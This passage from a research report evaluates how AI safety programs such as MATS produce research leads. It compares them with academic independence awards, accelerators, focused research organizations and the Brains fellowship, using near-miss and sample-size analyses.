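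The middle value of 30 percent is a judgment based on the traced careers. Hobbhahn, Riechers and Shai would probably have led research anyway, but MATS may have been decisive for Hoogland or Rumbelow. The high value of 60 percent would require most leads to have depended on a program, as Hoogland may have.

The estimate depends most on the share of leads who would not have become leads otherwise. With the other terms at their middle values, raising this share from 10 to 60 percent raises the estimate from 3 leads to 19. Raising the share of participants who became leads from 2 to 10 percent raises it from 4 to 19. Using 446 participants instead of 630 lowers the middle estimate only from 9 to 7.

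Nine leads in about five years would be a small number for such a large program, but MATS was mainly trying to produce contributors. A few leads may also be very valuable if each directs a team for years. The range of 1 to 38 is too wide to tell whether MATS is a good way to produce leads. MATS could narrow it considerably by checking what each alumnus does now and counting the leads instead of assuming a share, but it would still be uncertain how many of them would have become leads without MATS.

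### Several programs claim the same lead

Adding estimates for different programs would make the total less reliable, because many leads have had help from several programs and funders.

| Lead | Program in common | Others with a possible claim |
|---|---|---|
| Hobbhahn | MATS | AI Safety Camp, Long-Term Future Fund, Epoch, Open Philanthropy |
| Hoogland | MATS | Refine, through a co-founder; Open Philanthropy |
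| Riechers | MATS | PIBBSS, Apart Research, Astera |
| Rumbelow | MATS | Long-Term Future Fund, Open Philanthropy |
| Cloud | MATS | Donors on Manifund, Anthropic's fellowship |

The team behind the Long-Term Future Fund's grants explicitly lists Apollo as an outcome of its $30,103 grant (AI Risk Mitigation Fund, *Marius Hobbhahn*) and Leap as an outcome of its seed funding (AI Risk Mitigation Fund, *Jessica Rumbelow*). Open Philanthropy recommended about $2.2 million for Apollo, $1.6 million for Timaeus and $660,000 for MATS, so it could credit the same founders to both its organizational grants and its training grants.

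These claims can all be true. Suppose Hobbhahn needed the grant to do enough safety research to get into MATS, and needed MATS to find his colleagues. Removing either would have prevented Apollo, so the grantmaker and MATS could each correctly claim to have caused it. A funder deciding whether to keep either program should count the whole effect of losing it, but a funder who added the two claims together would count Apollo twice.

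Co-founders create a similar problem within a single program. If three fellows start one group, all three count as alumni founders, though perhaps only one chooses the research questions. Counting organizations instead would leave out a second founder who leads part of the work. The estimate above counts people, so its middle value is nine people, not nine organizations.

#### Remembered successes and recent cohorts

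Tracing careers backward also favors successes. MATS names Hobbhahn and Hoogland among the notable alumni of a cohort of 58, but most of the other members are much harder to follow. Programs' publicity would probably not mention someone who led two researchers for a year and then returned to software engineering, or someone whom a program discouraged. One respondent to the 2024 survey called the experience slightly negative and said it had slowed their involvement in AI safety. If such a person would otherwise have become a lead, an evaluator should subtract them from the program's total.

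The formula also omits the benefit of making someone a lead sooner. Luke Marks, another former participant whom Apart quotes, estimated that its fellowship had sped up his career by 1.5 to 2 years. A program that made ten people leads two years sooner would add 20 years of research leadership, even if all ten would have become leads eventually anyway.

Recent cohorts, by contrast, make the estimate too high, because hardly any of their members have had time to meet the twelve-month condition. Almost three of the nine attributable leads in the middle estimate come from counting the 184 people added since MATS reported 446 fellows. A better middle estimate is therefore about seven leads so far, with perhaps a few more to come from people who have already attended.

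## Academic independence awards: comparisons of winners and near-winners

The weakest number in the estimate for MATS was the share of leads who would not have become leads without the program. Academic funders are better placed to measure this because they score applicants and keep records of those they reject. Some of their awards also resemble programs for research leads, since they fund young scientists to run their own groups, sometimes years earlier than usual.

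Researchers have compared winners of several academic independence awards with people who narrowly missed them. Winning usually helps people get their next grant. It seems to have less effect on the quality of their research, and there is very little evidence on whether it makes them better at directing other people.

### Awards that buy early independence

A biomedical scientist in the United States normally finishes a PhD, spends about five years as a postdoc in someone else's laboratory, and then competes for a faculty job running their own. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest public funder of biomedical research, has two awards for people at this stage.

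The NIH Director's Early Independence Award, launched in 2011, lets exceptional scientists skip the postdoc. They apply within about 12 months of finishing their doctorate or clinical training. Winners receive an average of $250,000 a year in research costs for up to five years, and the NIH expects their host institution to advise them without acting as a mentor. NIH's *Funded Research* lists 2025 winners, and NIH (2026) invited applications for another round from June to September.

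The K99/R00 award pays a postdoc's salary for two years (the K99 phase) and then provides $250,000 a year for three years (the R00 phase) once the person has a faculty job. The NIH makes about 230 of these awards a year.

The European Research Council (ERC) offers Starting Grants of up to €1.5 million, usually over five years, to early-career researchers of any nationality who will work in the EU or an associated country. Panels of senior academics judge the project and the applicant on excellence alone. All three awards last much longer than most AI safety programs and are designed for people who will end up at a university or similar institution.

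### What the official evaluations found

The NIH commissioned an evaluation of the Early Independence Award once its first winners had finished. *Evaluation of the NIH Early Independence Award Initiative* (Tinkle, Han and colleagues, 2020) compared the 39 winners from 2011 to 2013 with 117 early-career scientists who had won an R01, the NIH's standard grant for an independent project. The winners who answered a survey had less than two years of research experience after their doctorate or clinical training, compared with an average of almost eight years in the R01 group.

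The two groups did about equally well afterward. Of the award winners, 44 percent went on to win an R01, and 43 percent of the R01 comparison group won another. In the survey, 40 percent of the winners and 28 percent of the R01 group reported that a university had hired them into a tenured position, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The winners' papers received more citations.

This suggests that some people can skip the postdoc without obvious harm to their careers. But with groups this small, the winners' true rate of getting an R01 could plausibly be anywhere from 17 percentage points below the comparison group's to 19 above it. The winners were also an elite group, and when Tinkle and colleagues first hoped to compare them with holders of similar private fellowships, 14 of the 17 people they found had also won the Early Independence Award. Because the comparison group was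 not made up of rejected applicants, the evaluation can't show what the winners would have done without the award.

Its survey is more useful on what people lack when they become independent early. Almost equal shares of the two groups (88 and 87 percent) said their scientific thinking was mature enough to shape a research program when they applied. But only 48 percent of the Early Independence winners felt prepared to manage technical staff, compared with 77 percent of the R01 group. One winner wrote that it took several years to find enough mentorship, "not to identify research questions or pursue my research aims" but to learn how to set up a group and supervise people. Only 25 winners and 39 others answered, and they were recalling how they felt up to nine years earlier. The result is still plausible, since people who skip a postdoc also skip several years of helping to run a laboratory.

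Five winners also said that becoming independent early had made them lose their status as new investigators, which helps people compete for a first R01. One of them had not produced enough preliminary results to apply for an R01 while that status would still have helped.

The usual measure of success for the K99/R00 is the share of winners who move to the second phase, because that normally means they have a faculty job. *Analysis of NIH K99/R00 awards and the career progression of awardees* (Woitowich and colleagues) reports a share of roughly 89 percent "on a rolling yearly basis". A review published with the paper gives conversion rates by race for 2007 to 2017, which work out to about 77 percent overall.

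Even the lower rate is high, but K99 winners are already strong candidates for faculty jobs. Woitowich and colleagues found that the institutions with the most NIH funding produced the most K99 winners and hired the most people entering the second phase. Winners then took another 4.6 to 7.4 years to get a major NIH grant such as an R01. At the National Cancer Institute, part of the NIH, the award seems to have improved people's chances of winning such a grant but not to have helped them win one sooner. People there could also get faculty jobs without the award.

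The ERC's own reports are weaker evidence. *The Long-Term Causal Effects of Winning an ERC Grant* (Ghirelli, Havari and colleagues, 2023) notes that these reports follow winners for two to five years, while most still have the grant, and do not compare them with unsuccessful applicants. ERC winners have received seven Nobel Prizes, which shows that the panels can recognize outstanding scientists but does not show that the grants caused their success.

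### How a near-miss comparison works

A near-miss comparison looks for a place where the decision to fund someone was almost arbitrary:

1. A panel scores the applicants, and the funder makes awards from the top of the ranking down until the money runs out.
2. Researchers take the people just above and just below the cutoff. Reviewers' scores are imprecise, so the side on which a borderline applicant lands is largely luck.
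3. They check that the two groups were alike before the decision, for instance in publications, years of experience and earlier grants.
4. They follow everyone in both groups for several years, including those who leave the field.
5. If the groups then differ by more than chance would explain, the difference is an estimate of what the award did.

Comparing winners with near-winners is the simplest form of a method called regression discontinuity. Larger studies also include applicants further from the cutoff, and adjust their results because higher-scoring applicants tend to do better even without an award.

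Funders don't always follow the scores exactly. They may reject a proposal above the cutoff because it is too expensive, or rescue one below it. Researchers then use a "fuzzy" version of the method:

**effect of the award = jump in the outcome at the cutoff ÷ jump in the share funded at the cutoff**

Suppose applicants just above the cutoff are 80 percentage points more likely to get the award than those just below it, and 8 points more likely to lead a group five years later. The award then raised the chance of leading a group by 10 points (8 ÷ 0.8) for applicants whose funding depended on which side of the cutoff they fell.

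The method works only if applicants can't precisely control their scores. If they could raise their scores past the cutoff, the people just above it would be unusually well connected or persistent. Researchers can look for signs of this, such as more scores than expected just above the cutoff.

A more basic limitation is that the result applies only to borderline applicants. An award could do nothing for the weakest winner and a great deal for the strongest, or the reverse. The comparison also measures the award against whatever the near-winners did next. If most of them found money elsewhere, the measured effect will be small, even if the research would have been impossible without funding. This is the right comparison for a funder deciding whether its program is necessary.

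### Does winning improve the research?

The best evidence that an early award raises output comes from NIH postdoctoral fellowships. Jacob and Lefgren (2011), in *The impact of NIH postdoctoral training grants on scientific productivity*, used all successful and unsuccessful applications from 1980 to 2000. Winning a fellowship led to about one additional publication over the next five years, a 20 percent increase.

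An earlier paper, *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity*, found that an R01 also produced about one additional publication, but this was only a 7 percent increase because R01 applicants publish much more than new doctorates. Jacob and Lefgren suggested that applicants who are denied a grant often get money from someone else. New doctorates probably have fewer other options, which would explain why the fellowship made a larger proportional difference to them.

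Other studies found no improvement. *The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) studied the Dutch Veni grant, which gives recent PhDs €250,000. It compared the two lowest-ranked winners in each competition with the two highest-ranked losers and found no jump at the cutoff in publications, citations or h-index, which combines the two.

Ghirelli and colleagues got the same result for ERC grants. Their data included 3,521 finalists for Starting Grants, of whom 2,117 won, and a similar number of finalists for a grant for established researchers. For people near the cutoff, they found no significant effect of winning on the quantity or quality of publications up to nine years later. ERC winners' work also does not appear to be more novel than that of unfunded researchers, although the ERC set out to support risky and groundbreaking projects.

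But when Ghirelli and colleagues compared how all the winners and all the rejected finalists had changed since before the decision, they found that the grants raised output and impact in several fields, including medicine and chemistry. The benefit seemed to come from the top-ranked applicants. The best people may make the best use of a large grant, or panels may have given the highest ranks to people whose careers were already accelerating. This second comparison assumes that winners and losers would have changed by the same amount without the grants, which is hard to believe when experts had just picked the winners for their promise.

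Grants have larger effects where other funding is scarce. Ghirelli and colleagues' review of earlier work describes a study by Ina Ganguli of small cash grants to scientists in the former Soviet Union, who had almost no other funding. The grants led to about two more publications per recipient within three years and kept recipients in science for longer. A national grant in Chile, practically the only source of research money there at the time, had a similar effect on publications. These results are consistent with the small effects in richer systems, where a good applicant who loses one competition can enter another.

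#### Long-term freedom

Support from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, an American charity, is closer than an NIH grant to what people with unusual agendas want. The institute tolerates early failure, lets its investigators change direction, and rewards long-term success. NIH grantees have shorter review cycles, promise specific results in advance, and are likely to lose their funding if a project fails.

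Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso compared Howard Hughes investigators with similar NIH-funded scientists. According to Ghirelli and colleagues' summary, the Howard Hughes investigators performed better, which suggests that patient funding and good feedback help people do more ambitious work.

That study used matching, comparing award winners with scientists whose records looked similar before the award. Matching can include the strongest winners, whom a near-miss comparison leaves out, but it can't adjust for anything missing from the records. The institute may have chosen people partly because their colleagues said they were about to do something important, and a matched scientist with the same number of papers might not have had that reputation. The evidence for long-term freedom is therefore weaker than the evidence that a Dutch grant did not raise citations, even though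 the question it addresses matters more for new agendas.

### Does winning help a career?

The Dutch grant had a much clearer effect on careers. Bol and colleagues found that 26 percent of narrow winners later won a mid-career grant, compared with 10 percent of near-misses. After eight years, the narrow winners had received more than twice as much in later grants as the near-misses, a difference of about €180,000. By 2018, 10 to 16 years after the competitions, 28 percent of the narrow winners and 19 percent of the near-misses were full professors.

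Professorships are the closest measure of research leads in these studies, since most full professors choose their questions and direct other people. Among borderline applicants, winners were about nine percentage points more likely than losers to become professors. This probably wasn't because the grant had made them better researchers, since their publications were no better. Committees may have treated the grant as a sign of quality, or the money may have let winners write stronger proposals.

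Near-winners were also less likely to ever apply for the mid-career grant (40 percent, against 59 percent of winners). Bol and colleagues found that this was not because near-winners had left academia or moved abroad. Among those who applied, about 25 percent of near-winners and 44 percent of winners succeeded. By a rough calculation from these figures, between a third and a half of the gap in mid-career grants is due to near-winners applying less often.

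This pattern, in which early success leads to more success regardless of merit, is called the Matthew effect. The Research on Research Institute has since tested it in a much larger dataset of 109,624 applications to 14 programs run by six funders in Europe and North America (*The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding*).

RoRI's *Largest study of its kind shows that the 'Matthew effect' in science* reports a much smaller effect than the one found in the Netherlands, although it presents the result as confirmation. Overall, 26 percent of early-career winners and 15 percent of losers later won another grant from the same funder. Near the cutoff, the figures were 20 and 18 percent. Most of the overall gap therefore came from differences between the applicants rather than from the award.

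The remaining effect came mainly from winners applying again more often, with no consistent sign that reviewers favored them. In the Dutch study, by contrast, winners who applied were also more likely to succeed. The Dutch system may be unusual, because one program dominates funding for young scientists and offers grants at successive levels. Most funders in the larger study had no strict cutoff, so each cutoff had to be estimated, which makes the comparison less exact.

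Ghirelli and colleagues found that ERC winners later received more EU funding than near-winners, but not more funding in total. Even the advantage in EU funding may come partly from their method. They excluded rejected applicants who won an ERC grant at a later attempt. Because ERC grants count as EU funding, this removed some of the most successful people from the comparison group.

#### Whether an early setback helps

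*Early-career setback and future career impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019) seemed to show that narrowly losing a grant helped scientists' careers. It compared 561 junior scientists who narrowly won an NIH R01 grant between 1990 and 2005 with 623 who narrowly lost. The grants averaged $1.3 million over five years. Before the funding decisions, the two groups were alike on all ten characteristics the researchers checked, including publications, citations and experience.

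Narrowly missing an award raised a scientist's chance of disappearing from the NIH system over the next decade by 12.6 percentage points. But among the near-winners who stayed, 16.1 percent of the papers they published in the first five years were among the top 5 percent most cited in their field and year, compared with 13.3 percent of the winners' papers. They published as many papers as the winners, although they received less NIH money at first.

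Wang and colleagues tested whether the losers were ahead only because the weaker ones had left. Suppose each group starts with five excellent scientists and five ordinary ones. If all the winners stay but the five ordinary losers quit, the remaining losers will look better on average, even though losing improved nobody. To correct for this, the researchers removed the winners with the fewest highly cited papers until both groups had lost the same share of people. The losers were still ahead, so the researchers concluded that failure had probably taught the losers something or made them work harder.

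The larger study casts doubt on that conclusion. Among people who applied again after five years, its near-misses also had more citations than its narrow winners, but the advantage disappeared when the researchers included everyone. They suspect that losers mostly reapply if their recent work has been highly cited, while winners reapply regardless. Removing the weakest winners wouldn't correct for this, because there may not be enough winners with equally high citations to make the groups comparable.

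That explanation is more convincing than the idea that rejection improves people, especially since some of Wang and colleagues' main estimates barely reached statistical significance. The evidence that rejection leads some people to leave is stronger. Even Wang and colleagues warned against deliberately creating obstacles for young scientists. Program staff who reject a promising researcher shouldn't assume that the researcher's persistence will make up for the rejection.

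### What carries over to AI safety

The lesson about management probably applies best to AI safety. An AI safety researcher who gets a first grant soon after a fellowship is likely to be as unready to manage staff as many Early Independence winners felt. Years spent helping to run a group may matter as much as the quality of a researcher's ideas.

The career benefit carries over less easily to AI safety. In academia, an award helps people advance along a fairly standard path to a permanent job leading a group. AI safety has no tenure track, so a resident who finishes two years at MATS may be better known but still has to find an employer or funder willing to pay for a team. Within an AI company, managers decide who leads and can observe a researcher's work directly, so they probably learn less from an outside award than a university would.

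Funding for new organizations is more like the Dutch system, because Project Tailwind also awards its grants in sequence. A founder who narrowly wins the first grant is well placed to apply for the second, while an equally good founder who narrowly loses may take a job and never apply again. Funders could reduce this waste at little cost. Bol and colleagues recommend telling rejected applicants how close they came, and Canada's health research agency gives some of its highest-ranked unsuccessful applicants bridge grants while they improve their proposals. These grants may be why the Matthew effect was less evident at that agency.

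A program's effect will also depend on its applicants' other options. Funding for AI safety is growing quickly, so someone who just misses a MATS residency in 2026 can apply to several other funders and companies. That person is like an American scientist who loses one NIH grant, and missing the residency is likely to have only a modest effect. People with few other routes into research are more like the Soviet scientists for whom one small grant made a large difference.

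The academic awards also gave people more time. A five-year grant compares with two years for the longest MATS residency and less for the first Tailwind grants. If the Howard Hughes results are right, people with unfamiliar agendas benefit from being allowed to fail for a while, which adds to the concern about the MATS Residency's quarterly reviews. People who expect very powerful AI within a few years may still prefer short grants, but they can't count on those grants to have the benefits of long ones.

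An evaluator in AI safety should also count the people who meet the four conditions for a research lead, rather than counting citations and publications as these studies do.

### Could an AI safety program run the same comparison?

To compare its winners and near-winners, a program would need to score its applicants, keep the scores, and find out several years later what happened to people on both sides of the cutoff. None of that is very expensive. The main difficulty is that the programs are small.

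Suppose 10 percent of near-misses become research leads, and a program raises this to 20 percent among people who narrowly get in. Doubling the share would be an excellent result. The usual formula for the number of people needed in each group is:

**n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²**

Here p₁ is the share of people who become leads without the program and p₂ is the share with it. The 1.96 sets a 5 percent chance that a program with no effect will appear to have one. The 0.84 gives the study 80 percent power, which is the chance of detecting a real effect of size p₂ − p₁. With p₁ = 0.10 and p₂ = 0.20, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.25 ÷ 0.01, or about 200 people in each group.

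The MATS Residency plans to take up to 30 people a year, so it would need more than six years to admit 200. Recruiting 200 usable residents would take longer, because some will be far above the cutoff. The table shows how long recruitment would take if all 30 residents a year were usable and, more realistically, if 10 were.

| Share becoming leads | People needed in each group | Years if 30 a year count | Years if 10 a year count |
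|---|---|---|---|
| Rises from 10% to 15% | About 680 | 23 | 68 |
| Rises from 10% to 20% | About 200 | 7 | 20 |
| Rises from 10% to 30% | About 60 | 2 | 6 |
| Rises from 10% to 40% | About 30 | 1 | 3 |

The evaluator would then have to wait a few more years to give the last cohort time to become leads. Some applicants will also turn down their place. If one in five did, the rise from 10 to 20 percent among participants would look like a rise from 10 to 18 percent among everyone offered a place, and the study would need about 290 people in each group. Adjusting for applicants' scores would increase that number further.

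Tinkle and colleagues calculated that their survey on the Early Independence Award could also reliably detect only large differences, and they warned against drawing firm conclusions from it. Wang and colleagues needed 16 years of applications to the world's largest biomedical funder to get about 600 people on each side of the funding cutoff. In the six-funder study, only 1,699 of the 40,369 early-career applicants were close enough to a cutoff to use.

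Several AI safety programs could combine their records, as those six funders did. But the same people often apply to more than one program, so someone narrowly rejected by one may be a resident at another. The study would then measure the benefit of getting into a particular program, which would be smaller than the benefit of getting into at least one program rather than none.

The MATS fellowship is a better candidate than the Residency because it is much larger. Mentors select their own fellows, so there is no single cutoff, but an evaluator could compare the last person accepted with the first person rejected in each stream and pool the results. Ghirelli and colleagues did much the same with ERC panels. If each cohort had 40 such pairs, five cohorts would provide 200 people in each group, which would take less than two years at MATS's 2026 pace. But the fellowship mainly trains contributors,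 so leads would be rarer. Detecting a rise from 5 to 10 percent in the share who become leads would take about 430 people in each group, or 11 cohorts.

A program could also choose at random among applicants it considers equally good. If MATS had 20 such people for the last 10 places in the Residency, a lottery would be fair to them and would remove any doubt about whether the scores had separated stronger people from weaker ones. It wouldn't reduce the number of people needed, so a lottery of that size would still have to run for about 20 years to detect an increase from 10 to 20 percent.

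Following even a few people who narrowly missed the Residency could help MATS estimate how many such people become research leads without it. If MATS followed ten of them and eight were research leads three years later, the true share for people like them would probably be between 44 and 97 percent, leaving limited room for the Residency to improve on it. If only one of the ten had become a lead, the share would probably be below 45 percent, leaving more room for improvement. Following ten people would take a few days of work.

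## Research founders outside AI safety: talent investors and focused research organizations

Academic awards mostly support scientists who will run a group at a university, so people who want to start something elsewhere need other backers. A talent investor picks a promising person and supports them while they work out what to build. A focused research organization (FRO) begins with a technical goal, which a full-time team spends several years trying to reach. AI safety funders have started to use parts of both models.

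### Backing a person before there is a project

Entrepreneur First, which began in London in 2011, recruits people who have neither a company nor a co-founder. It looks for unusual technical or industry knowledge and has each cohort try out partners and ideas full-time. Many pairs break up. Those that last pitch to Entrepreneur First, which invests in the ones it likes in return for a share of the company and relies on a few large successes to cover the cost of everyone else.

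The economist Tyler Cowen started Emergent Ventures in 2018 at the Mercatus Center, a research institute at George Mason University. Applicants send a short proposal, and Cowen makes most of the decisions himself, usually quickly. The grants are mostly small, and the program takes no equity. One person can back an applicant whom a committee would find too strange, but such a program is hard to evaluate because there are no panel scores for identifying applicants who narrowly missed out.

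The Activate Fellowship supports scientists and engineers who want to turn laboratory research into a product, usually in fields such as energy or materials, where development takes longer than most investors like. The fellowship lasts two years, and fellows keep ownership of their companies. Activate's *Over Five Billion Reasons to Believe* (2026) lists stipends, business training, mentoring from founders and an alumni network among the benefits. The 2025 cohort had 45 fellows. Fellows arrive with a technology they know well, so Activate takes less risk on the person than Entrepreneur First does.

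### What the results show

In March 2026, Activate counted about 300 fellows and alumni, more than 235 ventures, and over $5.5 billion in follow-on funding, which is money the ventures raised from others. That averages about $23 million per venture, but the typical venture has probably raised much less, since a few companies usually attract most of a portfolio's investment. The number of ventures is weak evidence of success, because people apply to Activate to start one.

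Activate has no comparison group, so these totals can't show how much the fellows would have raised without the program. In 2025, Activate introduced tools for understanding how fellows grow as leaders. Results from those tools would be more useful to a program for research leads than another funding total.

Better evidence comes from accelerators, which give young companies a few months of advice and often some money. In *The Effects of Business Accelerators on Venture Performance* (2018), Juanita Gonzalez-Uribe and Michael Leatherbee studied Start-Up Chile, a government program that gave each venture about $40,000 and a place in a shared office without taking equity. Judges scored the applicants, and the program admitted roughly the top 100 in each round. A minority of the admitted ventures then won a second competition for "schooling", which included mentoring and regular progress meetings.

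Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee compared narrow winners with narrow losers in two competitions, the first for entry to the program and the second for its schooling. They found no evidence that applicants who narrowly got in did better than those who narrowly missed out, so money and a desk alone seem to have done little. Participants who narrowly won the schooling as well later raised more money and grew more than those who narrowly lost. Part of that gain could be certification, since winning the second competition may have impressed investors.

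In *Do Accelerators Work? If So, How?* (2020), Benjamin Hallen, Susan Cohen and Christopher Bingham compared ventures that got into US accelerators with ventures that almost did, and interviewed people involved. Many of the accelerators, though not all, appeared to help. The researchers considered whether accelerators merely picked better companies or gave them a credential, and concluded that learning was a large part of the benefit. Founders consulted many mentors, customers and other founders in a short time, and heard objections before committing to a plan.

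These results suggest that a seed grant for AI safety research may do more good if somebody also questions the plan early and often. The MATS Residency's reviews every 12 weeks resemble the Chilean schooling more than the basic package of cash and office space. But the benefit probably won't be the same size in AI safety, because a founder with a new alignment agenda mostly gets opinions from experts who disagree with one another, which are less clear than a customer's refusal to buy a product. The accelerator studies also measured company performance, not whether founders directed research.

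### How a focused research organization works

A focused research organization (FRO) builds a tool, dataset or method that other scientists can use. Adam Marblestone and Sam Rodriques proposed FROs in a 2020 policy memo for the Federation of American Scientists. The following year, Marblestone and Anastasia Gamick founded Convergent Research, a nonprofit that launches them. *Field Notes on Moving Focused Research Organizations Forward* (Marblestone, Gamick and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical FRO as having 10 to 30 full-time employees and a budget of $20–50 million over three to seven years.

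Cultivarium, one of the first two, shows why a new kind of organization might be necessary. Biologists can't use most microbes because nobody knows how to grow them or put DNA into them. In the Clearer Thinking podcast interview *Science is learning from start-ups* (2023), Marblestone explained that a professor usually gets a grant to answer a scientific question about an organism, which leaves little time to work out the basic methods for handling it. A start-up could work them out, but its investors would have reason to object if it gave them away.

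An FRO also divides labor differently from a university laboratory, where each student needs a thesis and each postdoc wants to be first author on a paper. The FRO hires the mix of engineers, scientists and project managers its goal requires. They work on one system under a full-time head, and few choose their own questions.

#### From proposal to organization

Convergent Research's *Get involved* describes a process with several stages:

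1. Staff look for missing tools through workshops, white papers and conversations with scientists. Anyone can also submit a proposal of a few pages.
2. Staff assess the idea, consult experts in the field and go back to the proposers with questions.
3. Convergent looks for an interested donor, because it does not fund FROs itself. A donor with $10 million or more can anchor a new one.
4. The founders write a long technical proposal with specific milestones and a plan for getting the results into use. Outside experts usually help to review and improve it.

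This takes a long time. The team behind E11 Bio, the other of the first two, spent most of a year working out how to build a cheaper system for mapping the brain's wiring, and kept planning after the launch. Convergent also asks donors for smaller gifts of about $1 million to pay founders to test the riskiest parts of an idea full-time while they write the proposal.

Convergent Research rejects some ideas because they don't need an FRO. It sends projects back to universities if an ordinary laboratory could do them with more money, and to investors if a start-up could do them without changing its mission. It also turns down plans to hire 20 excellent researchers and let them pursue individual projects in the same building. Such plans resemble the Anchor track of the MATS Residency, which may be a good use of money but is a different kind of institution from an FRO. Convergent has rejected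 three or four other ideas because they might do harm.

A British version of the process added a training period. Convergent ran it with the Advanced Research + Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds ambitious research for the UK government. According to Marblestone and colleagues, nearly 100 teams or individuals applied, and five founding teams got places in a six-month residency. It offered workshops, mentors, and legal and financial advice, and ended with a presentation to funders. Convergent's *Call for Focused Research Organizations* said in advance that one or two teams were likely to win funding.

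Two of the five teams launched. ARIA's *Designing organisations for unsolved problems* (2026) announced £7 million for Echo Labs, which will measure and forecast the condition of ecosystems, and £14 million for Meridial, which is building a microscope system to track connections in living brains. At least one of the three teams that did not launch had been working on hardware for governing AI.

#### Milestones and management

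Convergent first modeled its milestones on those of DARPA, the American military research agency, which writes specific numerical goals into its contracts. These milestones proved too rigid, because founders couldn't predict years ahead which intermediate results would matter. The usual targets for start-ups, such as revenue and number of users, didn't fit either. Marblestone and colleagues now recommend a fixed long-term aim, points at which the team decides whether to abandon the project, and short-term goals that the team revises several times a year.

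Some founders also struggled to make important decisions quickly, release imperfect work, or manage a growing team. Convergent now recommends executive coaching and early hires with industry experience. It provides some human resources services, sits on the FROs' boards, and can help change an executive team that isn't working. An independent founder in AI safety seldom has anyone with the standing to help make such a change.

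Good scientists have given up academic freedom to join large FRO teams for a few years, which Convergent initially worried they wouldn't do. Recruits have included department chairs and people who helped found corporate laboratories. However, FROs struggle to match what big technology companies pay for some jobs.

#### Whether the heads are new research leads

The head of a focused research organization (FRO) directs other researchers and controls a budget for years. Most heads probably chose the agenda too, since founders usually write the proposal. Launching an FRO therefore almost guarantees at least one research lead, by the definition used for AI safety.

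It is much less certain that Convergent creates new leads. Many of these people had already run large projects or reached senior academic posts, so Convergent has often moved an existing lead to a more suitable institution. That can be very useful for science, but it doesn't increase the number of people who can lead.

The FRO model is also an expensive way to produce leads. Convergent has raised almost $400 million since 2021, and by April 2026 it had launched ten FROs in the United States and two in Britain. If all the money went to those twelve, they would have about $33 million each. Most of that pays for scientific work that the donors wanted anyway. Still, a typical FRO has one overall head and perhaps 20 people carrying out the plan, a ratio much like the one interviewees asked for in MATS's 2024 survey of AI safety groups' needs.

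### When the first terms end

The first FROs are only now reaching the end of a five-year term. MIT dates the launch of Cultivarium and E11 Bio to 2021, but E11 Bio's *Focused Research Organization* dates its launch to 2022. Convergent still listed both as FROs in spring 2026. In FAS's *NSF Plans to Supercharge FRO-style Independent Labs*, an interview from late 2025, Marblestone said, without giving names, that a few FROs had already become new nonprofits and that the first major commercial spinouts would follow soon.

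Cultivarium arranged its next source of work while it was still a Convergent FRO. In late 2025, the local newsletter Watertown Bio reported that a British program had chosen it as one of its first "frontier research contractors", and in January 2026 it was still advertising jobs as a Convergent FRO. Renaissance Philanthropy's *UK Horizons* explains that these contractors pursue a technical vision through a mix of contracts and grants, as the engineering firm Bolt, Beranek & Newman did when it helped build the early internet. Cultivarium will stay in Massachusetts.

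Forest Neurotech is developing ultrasound brain implants that don't penetrate the brain, with funding from philanthropists including Eric Schmidt. Its chief executive, Sumner Norman, has since co-founded Merge Labs, a company in the same field. Merge raised $252 million, at least five times the budget of a typical FRO, according to Sourcery's *Merge Labs Raises $252M from OpenAI, Bain, & Gabe Newell*. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) confirms that OpenAI joined the seed round. Investors evidently see commercial value in the field, but donors who paid for a public good will want to know how much of the later work stays open. Norman was already a research lead before Merge existed, so his role there doesn't increase the number of research leads.

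The Lean FRO develops Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. In an early plan, its staff said they hoped to turn the organization into a foundation like those that support Linux and the Rust language. The Lean FRO is now in its fourth year and has published a plan running to February 2027. Lean has many users, including AI companies that need to check proofs their models write, so the organization has a better chance than most of finding long-term support.

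These cases are promising, but they don't yet show how often FROs succeed, and they are the ones that people outside Convergent have had reason to write about. Gamick told the National Academies that Convergent treats losing momentum after the term ends as a separate risk from the technology not working. A team can therefore meet its technical milestones and still leave behind a tool that nobody maintains.

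Convergent Research's *A mission control for frontier technology* includes a notice that Marblestone will step down as chief executive on December 1, 2026, and become an adviser.

### Brains and training for program leaders

FROs hire their own teams, but a research leader can also coordinate groups that belong to other institutions. DARPA's program managers, for example, define a goal, pay several laboratories and companies to work on parts of it, and shift funding as results come in. The job requires scientific judgment and the ability to direct people who don't work for you, and most scientists have little chance to practice it.

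Brains, a 15-week, part-time accelerator, tries to teach it. Ben Reinhardt runs the program through Speculative Technologies, a nonprofit research organization. He previously helped people form teams at Entrepreneur First in Singapore, according to Foresight Institute's *Ben Reinhardt*. Reinhardt (2025) invited applications for the 2026 Brains cohort from people with a deep technical background and an idea too ambitious for a start-up or a single academic laboratory.

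The fellows' main task is to turn such an idea into a research program that somebody could fund. Alina Chan, a 2025 fellow, is planning an atlas of research that could cause pandemics, to help governments and funders track and regulate that work (Speculative Technologies' *Meet the 2025 Brains Fellows*). The plan has a concrete product and named users, but it would need cooperation from many outside organizations.

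Brains began with a 2023 grant from OSV, a private funder, so even its earliest fellows have had only about three years to get a program running. The Fels Institute of Government at the University of Pennsylvania has a project on Brains' impact and makes a convincing case for the need for it, noting that funders have very few ways to find people with the right skills. A useful evaluation would count how many fellows obtained a budget and used it to direct other groups, because completing the course and writing a good plan would show only that they were ready to try.

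People who do reach that stage would fit the definition of a research lead, though unusually, because a program manager who chose the question and allocates the money directs other researchers through contracts, even with no staff. AI safety may have room for more program managers, since many of the relevant experts have university posts they don't want to leave. The Alignment Project funded 60 separate projects, and a program manager could have tried to direct some of them toward a shared result.

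### What AI safety programs have copied

AI safety programs have counterparts to many of these methods, though some organizers may have arrived at them independently.

| Feature | Outside AI safety | In AI safety | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching co-founders inside the program | Entrepreneur First | Catalyze's pilot | Many suitable people looking at the same time |
| Quick grants to individuals | Emergent Ventures | First stage of Project Tailwind | A funder who judges people well |
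| Paid time to develop a plan | Activate | MATS Incubation, GovAI's entrepreneur-in-residence | Someone willing to fund the result |
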